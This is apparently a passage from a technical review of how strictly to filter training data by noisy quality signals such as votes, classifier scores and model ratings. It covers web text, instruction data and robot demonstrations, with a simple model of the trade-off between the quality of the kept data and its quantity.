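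A percentile filter keeps the same posts whether it uses raw vote counts or their logarithms, because taking logarithms, like converting to log-odds, does not change the posts' order. Taking logarithms first therefore does not make the filter safer. To change which posts are kept, a developer needs other information, for example to divide votes by views or compare posts that had similar exposure. In this example, luck multiplies skill, and the noise is normal on the log scale. The theorem about heavy-tailed noise concerns luck that adds to skill, so the heavy tail of the raw counts does not show that strict filtering is dangerous here.

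In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts. They wanted the votes in each pair to show which story readers preferred, so they discarded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with nearly equal votes. They also kept a pair only if the winner was posted later. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so a later story that gets more votes probably appealed more to readers. The winner was the longer story in 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

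They then trained a small reward model on different versions of the data. Without the correction for timing, its accuracy stopped improving at 65%. With timing corrected but not length, it reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. The fully corrected data gave better results than either, even though the other versions had at least nine times as many pairs. The test stories had gone through the same corrections, which favors the model trained on fully corrected data. Readers may have had good reasons to prefer some of the longer stories, in which case balancing the lengths also removed some real differences in skill.

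*VASTU* (2026) offers some evidence that luck alone doesn't determine which comments get the most upvotes. It tested how well four kinds of model could distinguish highly upvoted Reddit comments from low-scoring ones in the same forum. All four did best when "highly upvoted" meant the top 1%, worse when it meant the top 5%, and worst when it meant the top 10%. If luck alone had decided which comments reached the top 1%, their text would not have been more distinctive. A stricter cut-off therefore selects more strongly for something in the text, but that could be a style the forum rewards rather than quality.

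### Votes as a filter for training text

Developers of early large language models used votes because they were free. In 2019, OpenAI built WebText, GPT-2's training data, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). The threshold was low enough for chance to matter. If votes arrived independently, a link good enough to average three votes would pass 58% of the time, and one good enough to average half as many would pass 19%.

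Smaller datasets for teaching models to follow instructions used votes and ratings more strictly. LIMA, a 2023 collection of a thousand examples, took many of them from high-scoring answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The Guanaco models, also from 2023, were trained on conversations from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and ranked assistant replies, using only the top-ranked reply at each point in a conversation.

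WebText was too small for GPT-3, so OpenAI trained a simple classifier to recognize pages that resembled WebText and used it to filter Common Crawl. The filter discarded about 98.7% of the data and applied Reddit voters' taste to pages they had never voted on. Some later filters also depend on votes. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, the strictest filter in the tests by Mohri and colleagues, learned partly from high-scoring posts in a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

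### Gao's test of stricter filtering

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested whether such a filter works better when it discards more. OpenAI had not released its data, so Gao used a similar classifier trained to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl pages from those in OpenWebText2, a public imitation of WebText that also consists of pages from upvoted Reddit links. The classifier gives each page a score s between 0 and 1.

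Like OpenAI, Gao did not use a sharp threshold. The filter draws a random number from a Pareto distribution and keeps the page if the number exceeds 1 − s. With the distribution starting at zero, a page passes with probability

(2 − s)^(−α),

where a larger α makes the filter stricter. A page with a score of 1 always passes. A page with a score of 0 passes half the time at α = 1 and once in 256 times at α = 8. Gao trained models at six settings:

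| α | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pages discarded | 41% | 64% | 76% | 83% | 88% | 93% |

At every setting, Gao ran the filter until it had produced 40 GB of text, so the stricter filters drew on more of the archive. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained for the same number of steps. Gao then tested the models on 13 tasks, including everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and medical questions.

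Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Several tasks showed no clear trend because the models were close to guessing or the results varied too much, but most of the others followed the same pattern. The strictest filter was almost never the best. The best setting differed between tasks, and accuracy on PubmedQA, a set of questions about medical research, dropped suddenly. Gao's error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not for differences between training runs, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

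Every model had 40 GB of data, so a lack of data cannot explain the fall. Gao attributes it to regressional Goodhart, arguing that a strict filter keeps pages that score well but merely resemble good text. But if the noise in the scores were log-concave and independent of page quality, pages with higher scores would be better on average, so raising α would not lower quality. Independent noise with heavy tails could make quality fall, but only back toward the average of the unfiltered archive.

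The classifier's errors depend on the text, as a reward model's do, and Gao's second experiment shows some of them. A new classifier estimated how much of the filtered text resembled books rather than OpenWebText. That share stayed about the same until the filter discarded around 60% of pages, and then it fell sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts declined in the same way, but earlier. Gao reasons that both shares should have risen if the filter had selected for quality in general, because low-quality web pages look nothing like books or medical abstracts.

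This test is not fully independent of the filter. The new classifier contrasted books with OpenWebText, so selecting pages that resemble OpenWebText will, almost by definition, tend to lower their resemblance to books. The share of book-like text did not fall at first, which is more informative. A mild filter probably removes mostly junk, such as lists of links and broken pages, which resemblance to upvoted pages helps identify. A stricter filter also has to remove some decent text, and it keeps more of the kinds that Reddit users link to.

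That is closer to the extremal type of Goodhart's law, in which the relation between proxy and goal changes at high scores, than to the regressional type. The equation U = V + X also assigns each page a value separately, but a page's value to a learner depends on what else is in the data. Even if every page that Gao's strictest filter kept was good, a language model could still do worse because it had seen few books and medical abstracts. The differences between tasks support this explanation, since a general decline in quality should have hurt most tasks at about the same point.

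Gao does not expect the best setting to carry over to other classifiers, tasks or datasets. The experiment also held the amount of training fixed, which matters because Mohri and colleagues later found that filtering web text stops helping after enough training.

### Cut-offs on text rated by models

Developers now often ask a language model to rate text. Such ratings are cheap and can be very consistent. In the counseling study, repeated ratings by the model Fable 5 had a reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.20 for one expert's rating on the same scale. But *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* calculated the model's figure from three runs of the same model, so it shows only that the model rates consistently. Any bias that recurs across runs counts as reliability. The experts' figure compares different people, so their individual biases count as noise.

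Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, tested strict filters on 300,000 instruction-response examples. They had a language model rate each example from 0 to 5, corrected the ratings for likely errors, and kept the examples with the highest corrected ratings, preferring unusual examples when ratings were tied. The table shows average scores on five tests of knowledge, truthfulness, reasoning and other languages, for filters that used GPT-4o-mini's ratings. They did not report a result for LLaMA-2 with the smallest set.

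| Model trained | Best 1,000 (0.3%) | Best 10,000 (3.3%) | Random 10,000 | All 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 61.4 | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.1 | 52.0 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | – | 36.6 | 35.8 | 38.0 |

For the two newer models, keeping 3.3% of the data worked better than keeping either 0.3% or everything. The random selections help explain why, because they show the effect of having less data without the benefit of choosing it well. For LLaMA-3.1, reducing the data to a random 10,000 examples lowered the score by only 0.3 points, and choosing the examples by rating added 4.0. For the older and weaker LLaMA-2, the reduction lowered the score by 2.2 points, and the ratings recovered only 0.8 of them. With a different model as the rater, the filtered set matched the full data at 38.0. A much stricter filter can work for a model that already has most of the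 abilities it needs.

Training made five passes over every dataset, so the models trained on the smallest sets got far fewer updates. This may make those sets look worse than they should, as may also have happened in the Atari tests.

The correction method resembles shrinkage. It assumes that an example and the two examples closest to it in meaning deserve the same rating. If so, the pattern of agreement between neighbors can be used to estimate how often the rater gives a rating of j to an example whose true score is i. Bayes' rule then gives the expected number of wrong ratings at each level. The method changes that many ratings to match their neighbors, starting with those that fit worst. Because high ratings are rare, this tends to lower deserved 5s toward 3, the most common rating. Pang and colleagues added a safeguard that limits how many ratings change.

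Neighboring examples can deserve different ratings. Two examples in the data contain a question about the color of Mars. The rater gave 2 to the answer "Rusty Red" and 5 to a full sentence about the Red Planet. Correcting ratings toward those of their neighbors would erase that difference, whether or not it was justified.

Pang and colleagues tried the correction with three raters and three trained models. It raised the average test score in eight of the nine combinations and left the ninth unchanged, with an average gain of about 0.8 points. This consistency is more convincing than any single result. For example, when LLaMA-3.1 was trained with ratings by GPT-4o-mini, the correction raised the average from 60.2 to 61.4, but most of that gain came from solving 11 more of 200 mathematics problems, which could easily be chance. Choosing a strict cut-off and a good model to train mattered more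 here than correcting the ratings. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) uses the same model of rating errors but has a language model rewrite the low-rated examples so that developers need not discard them.

Some filters for web text also use ratings by models instead of votes. To create FineWeb-Edu, developers used a model to rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They compared several cut-offs by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens for each one. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that keeping pages rated 3 or higher gave the best average accuracy, so a stricter cut-off was again worse. This filter also changed the mix of topics, as Gao's did. Education and history became more common, while business, law and entertainment became rarer. The best cut-off for average test accuracy may therefore be too strict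 for a model that must write about those rarer subjects.

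## Which kept fraction works best

The most successful filters kept very different shares of their data, from 3% of a set of instruction examples to every frame of an Atari game. A stricter filter usually raises the average skill of the demonstrations but leaves the learner with fewer of them. A simple formula describes the trade-off between the two.

### A formula for the trade-off

This formula is only an illustration. Suppose that skill and noise are normal and independent, and measure performance relative to the average demonstration. A perfect clone of the kept group would then score √r·σ_V·i(p), which is the group's mean skill. A real clone scores less because it learns from only pN of the N demonstrations. If this learning error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, then

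performance = √r·σ_V·i(p) − C/(pN),

where C is larger for tasks that take more examples to learn.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) derived a bound with a similar structure in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* One term depends on how far the demonstrators are from the best policy, and the other is proportional to 1/N. They point out that filtering reduces N to pN but can shrink the first term by removing poor episodes. If every demonstrator is optimal, filtering only makes the bound worse.

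To find the best p, suppose that the filter currently keeps n = pN demonstrations and the researcher adds the next one in the ranking. Its expected skill is √r·σ_V·z_p, so it lowers the group's mean skill by 1/n of the gap between the group's mean and its own skill. It also lowers the learning error by about 1/n of its current size. The two effects cancel when the gap equals the learning error:

√r·σ_V·(i(p) − z_p) = C/(pN).

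Multiplying by p and dividing by √r·σ_V gives

φ(z_p) − p·z_p = C / (N√r·σ_V).

The left side rises steadily from zero as p grows, so there is exactly one solution. Anything that raises the right side makes the best filter looser. Less data, less reliable scores, a smaller spread in skill and a task that is harder to learn all have this effect.

The table uses σ_V = 1 and the assumption that keeping 10% is best when scores are perfectly reliable. The last column replaces the 1/(pN) error with one proportional to the fourth root of 1/(pN), the rate in the bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues.

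| Change | Best fraction, error ∝ 1/(pN) | Best fraction, error ∝ (1/(pN))^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Reliability falls from 1 to 0.25 | 18% | 37% |
| One-tenth of the data | 56% | 30% |
| Ten times the data | 1.4% | 2.5% |

Both versions predict the same direction for every change, but different sizes. In the first, lowering the reliability to 0.25 changes the best fraction as much as losing half the data. In the second, it has a larger effect than losing nine-tenths of the data. The formula therefore can't give a reliable exact cut-off unless we know how fast the learner improves with more examples.

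In the first version, the best number of demonstrations to keep varies much less than the best fraction. It is 56 out of a hundred, 100 out of a thousand and about 135 out of ten thousand. Keeping too few demonstrations lowers the clone's performance more than keeping too many. With a thousand perfectly scored demonstrations, performance is 1.28 at the best fraction of 10%, 0.85 at 40% and 0.44 at 2.5%.

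### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes equal, normal noise. With unequal or heavy-tailed noise, the best fraction can be larger than the formula gives.

The formula also assumes that a clone learns the same amount from any hundred good episodes. If the top hundred all follow one route, the clone learns little about the rest of the game. The formula doesn't give any value to discarded episodes either, although a poor player's episodes can still help a clone learn to read the screen.

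The formula finds the best filter for training a clone, but another method may use the same data better. Kumar and colleagues compared clones of a scripted expert with CQL trained on an equal amount of data from a noisier version of that expert. On three robot manipulation tasks, the clones succeeded 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time, and CQL 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4%. They also expect methods like CQL to beat filtered cloning on long tasks, because they can combine good parts of different episodes.

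The next table compares the formula's direction with the experiments from earlier sections.

| Experiment | Best kept fraction | What the formula suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, robot data from a learning agent | 10%, the strictest tried | Strict, because skill varies widely |
| Chen and colleagues, robot data from one policy | Little difference from 10% to 100% | Loose, because skill varies little |
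| Chen and colleagues, Atari | 100% | Loose, because images are hard to learn from |
| Zhou and colleagues, robot arm | 100%, by a small margin | Loose, because skill varies little |
| Pang and colleagues, instruction examples | 3.3% for two newer models, 100% for an older one | Stricter for models that need fewer examples |
| Gao, web text | Between the loosest and the strictest | The strictest, because every model had equally much text |

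The formula fits the first five rows, but this is weak support for it. Nobody measured C or the spread of skill in these experiments, so the reasons in the last column are guesses made after the results were known. Gao's result contradicts the formula, which omits any loss of variety and errors that depend on the text.

### When dropping data improves a model

The formula assumes that some data is worth removing. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) studied when this is true in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*. In their setting, a researcher has many unlabeled examples and a rough model that predicts their labels, and uses the predictions to choose which examples to label and train on.

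They proved that training on a selected part can beat training on everything. A simple case shows how. Suppose that many instruments measure the same quantity and a researcher takes the plain average of their readings. Dropping a small share ε of the readings, each with noise variance s², changes the variance of the average by a factor of about

1 + 2ε − ε·s²/σ²,

where σ² is the average noise variance of all the readings. The 2ε is the cost of having fewer readings, and the last term is the benefit of removing noisy ones. Dropping them therefore helps only if s² is more than twice σ². A merely below-average reading is still worth keeping.

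The benefit also depends on weighting all the remaining data equally. If the researcher gives each reading its best weight, more data never makes the result worse, because a noisy reading can get a small weight. Kolossov and colleagues proved that the same holds for optimally weighted selection in their setting. Some of the gain from a hard cut-off therefore comes from removing examples that a better method would have given less weight.

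They also found that the best selection rule changes with the fraction kept. At a low fraction, the examples that look most informative individually may resemble each other, so the best rule compares each candidate with the other selected examples. In an image classification test, good selection with as little as 40% of the data kept the error close to the full sample's, and larger selected sets sometimes had a lower error than the full sample.

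In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) calculated the exact error of a simple classifier for every kept fraction. They used a filter that keeps the hardest examples and compared four cases, with little or abundant data and with accurate or inaccurate labels. Keeping everything was best except when data was abundant and the labels were accurate, where a small selection was best.

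The effect of data size matches the formula. The result for inaccurate labels is weaker evidence against filtering poor demonstrators than it seems, because the filter in that comparison selected examples only by difficulty, regardless of whether their labels were right, and its difficulty estimates were as inaccurate as the labels. A filter on returns at least uses evidence about whether the behavior worked.

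Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain conflicting results from language models trained to solve mathematics problems. On AIME, an American school competition, one model scored 53.3% after training on 59,000 examples and 56.7% after training on 1,000 selected from them. The difference is one question out of 30. On the hardest AIME questions, more data generally helped. Scores were 28.4% with 1,000 examples, 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million, although the examples came from different collections. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the model could already solve the average question and needed only a little refinement, while the hard questions required it to learn something new. If so, the best fraction to keep depends on the task as well as the data.

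### Longer training favors a looser filter

The best fraction also depends on the length of training. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained models to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs from the web. They tested a popular filter that keeps the 10% of pairs whose image and caption match best. When training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats, average accuracy was 7.5 points higher with the filtered data than with the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million samples, when each filtered pair had been used around 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

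To predict the best cut-off, Goyal and colleagues modeled how fast data loses its value with repetition. They describe the error after n samples as

a·n^b + d,

where b is negative and d is the error that no amount of training removes. A more negative b means more useful data. Each repetition moves b closer to zero, by half every τ passes. On the first pass, b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After about four passes over the best tenth, repeating it was less useful than a first pass over the fourth-best.

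According to the researchers' fitted curves, keeping the top 10% works best for up to 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. At the first switch, the model has been trained on each pair in the top 10% about eight times. The curves matched tests on combinations of data that were not used to fit them, but the researchers warn that the values may change for a much larger pool.

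This finding qualifies the formula, which assumes that training continues until the learner can gain nothing more from the data. In a short run, even a small filtered set provides enough fresh examples, so the run's length limits the learner more than the amount of data does, and a strict filter does little harm. In a long run, the learner keeps seeing the same examples from a small set, so adding worse data helps.

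The best fraction also depends on the size of the model. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text eventually produced better language models than filtered text. With an 80-million-parameter model, this happened on the smallest pool but not on the largest. A researcher who compares fractions in short runs with a small model may therefore choose too strict a filter for the final run.

### Removing robot demonstrations

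Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect and vary greatly with the operator's skill, so several recent studies have tested how to remove the bad ones. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared filters with two baselines: training on all the data and training on random subsets the same size as the filtered ones. Comparing against random subsets separates the benefit of choosing well from the harm from having less data.

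The demonstrations came from robomimic, a public collection recorded by operators of mixed skill. One filter kept the shortest demonstrations, since skilled operators tend to finish sooner. Another estimated how much each demonstration contributed to a measure of how varied the set was. The table shows success rates for Diffusion Policy, a common type of robot controller trained by imitation, on two tasks: placing a can in a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a peg (Square).

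| Task and filter | Kept | Filtered data | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, shortest | 50% | 76.5% | 70.7% (random 50%) |
| Square, shortest, original test | 75% | 86.7% | 76.7% (all data) |
| Square, shortest, revised test | 75% | 79.5% | 80.5% (all data) |
| Square, variety measure | 25% | 41.7% | 59.8–62.5% (three random subsets) |
| Can, variety measure | 25% | 74.0% | 94.7% (random 25%) |

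The second and third rows come from the same three training runs. In the revised test, Xu and colleagues changed the number of attempts, the random seed for the attempts and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to report. The filter's 10-point advantage became a 1-point deficit. Because they changed all three at once, we can't tell which change mattered. After a correction for testing many filters, none was significantly better than using all the data, though the uncertainty was wide enough that a useful benefit remains possible.

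The formula suggests how large that benefit might be on Square. Training on a random half of the data should double the learning error. Success fell from 76.7% to 70.7%, so the error with all the data would be about 6 points. A policy trained on a random quarter should then succeed 58.7% of the time, a little below the rates Xu and colleagues observed. Choosing the shortest half instead of a random half added 5.8 points, so √r·σ_V would be about 7.3 points. With these values, the best filter keeps about 75% of the demonstrations but improves on the full dataset by only about 1 point. If the full-data rate was 80.5%, as in the revised test, the best filter keeps about 90% and gains 0.3 points.

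This estimate is rough because the figures may come from different test conditions, but it suggests that most of the original 10-point gain was luck. Confirming a real gain of 1 point would take about 14,000 attempts with each dataset, even if chance in the attempts were the only source of noise.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a test on a real robot arm whose task was to open a microwave. The researchers adapted a large pretrained robot model to each participant's demonstrations, once with all of them and once with the best 60%. Both versions received 10,000 training updates, so filtering did not shorten training. Each version then made 20 attempts. At a success rate near 50%, the difference between two sets of 20 attempts has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the test can reliably detect only very large effects for any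 one participant.

Other studies have mostly tried to improve the score instead of searching for the best fraction. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on all the demonstrations and recorded its attempts. They trained a classifier to distinguish the successes from the failures, then used it to filter the original demonstrations. Robots trained on the filtered set succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than those trained on all the demonstrations. The robot's attempts can reveal problems that the human recordings alone do not, such as a delicate movement that a person can perform but the robot usually gets wrong.

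*CUPID* (2025) also uses the robot's own attempts to estimate how much each demonstration contributes to the trained robot's success. The paper reports that intuitive quality measures can do worse than choosing demonstrations at random, as the variety measure later did in Xu and colleagues' tests. With such a measure, keeping a smaller fraction of the demonstrations makes the trained robot perform worse.

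*Quality over Quantity* (2026) kept as many demonstrations as there were successful ones in the data. On a banana-picking task with a real robot, training on its selection gave a success rate of 86.7%, compared with 56.7% for the best rival selection method. In simulation, its success rate was 99.2%. These comparisons show that its ranking was better at that fraction, but not that the fraction was the best one. According to the paper, training on fewer demonstrations can lower success below what the full dataset achieves.

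### Choosing a fraction from test runs

Finding the best fraction takes test runs, as the paper that introduced %BC pointed out. Researchers usually train a clone on each of several fractions and keep the one that performs best. But these runs are noisy too, so choosing the highest result brings back the winner's curse.

Suppose a researcher trains clones on five different fractions of the demonstrations and tests each in 20 attempts, and all five clones have a true success rate of 70%. The highest of the five test scores will average 81.5%, so the researcher will, on average, report a gain of more than 11 points that does not exist. With 200 attempts each, the highest score still averages almost 4 points too high.

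Testing each clone only a few times also makes it hard to identify a fraction that really is better. If one clone has a true success rate of 80% and the other four have 70%, the researcher will choose the better one only about half the time with 20 attempts per clone, but over 95% of the time with 200.

Published comparisons sometimes report results chosen this way. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried keeping 2% and 10% of the data for %BC, ran 100 test episodes for each setting and training run, and reported the better setting. They tuned the rival methods the same way. With only two settings and this many episodes, the inflation is probably small. Kumar and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for plain cloning and acknowledged that this gave cloning an unfair advantage over the methods they favored.

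As with top-scoring demonstrations, the researcher can correct for luck by scoring the winner again and reporting only the new result. In the example, a hundred new attempts would bring the winner's score from 81.5% back near its true value of 70%, with a standard error of about 4.6 points. The clone trained on all the data needs new attempts too, because the researcher compares the winner with it to decide whether to filter at all. If attempts are limited, the researcher can test every fraction briefly and use most of the attempts to retest the two or three leaders, as long as the final figures come from attempts not used to choose the winner.

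Testing a clone on new attempts reduces the luck of the test but not the luck of training. Two clones trained on the same data can perform differently because they started from different random settings, as the large spread between Atari training runs shows. A thousand tests of one clone measure that clone precisely but give little evidence of whether the fraction it was trained on would win again. To find that out, the researcher has to train several new clones on each of the leading fractions and compare the average score for each fraction.
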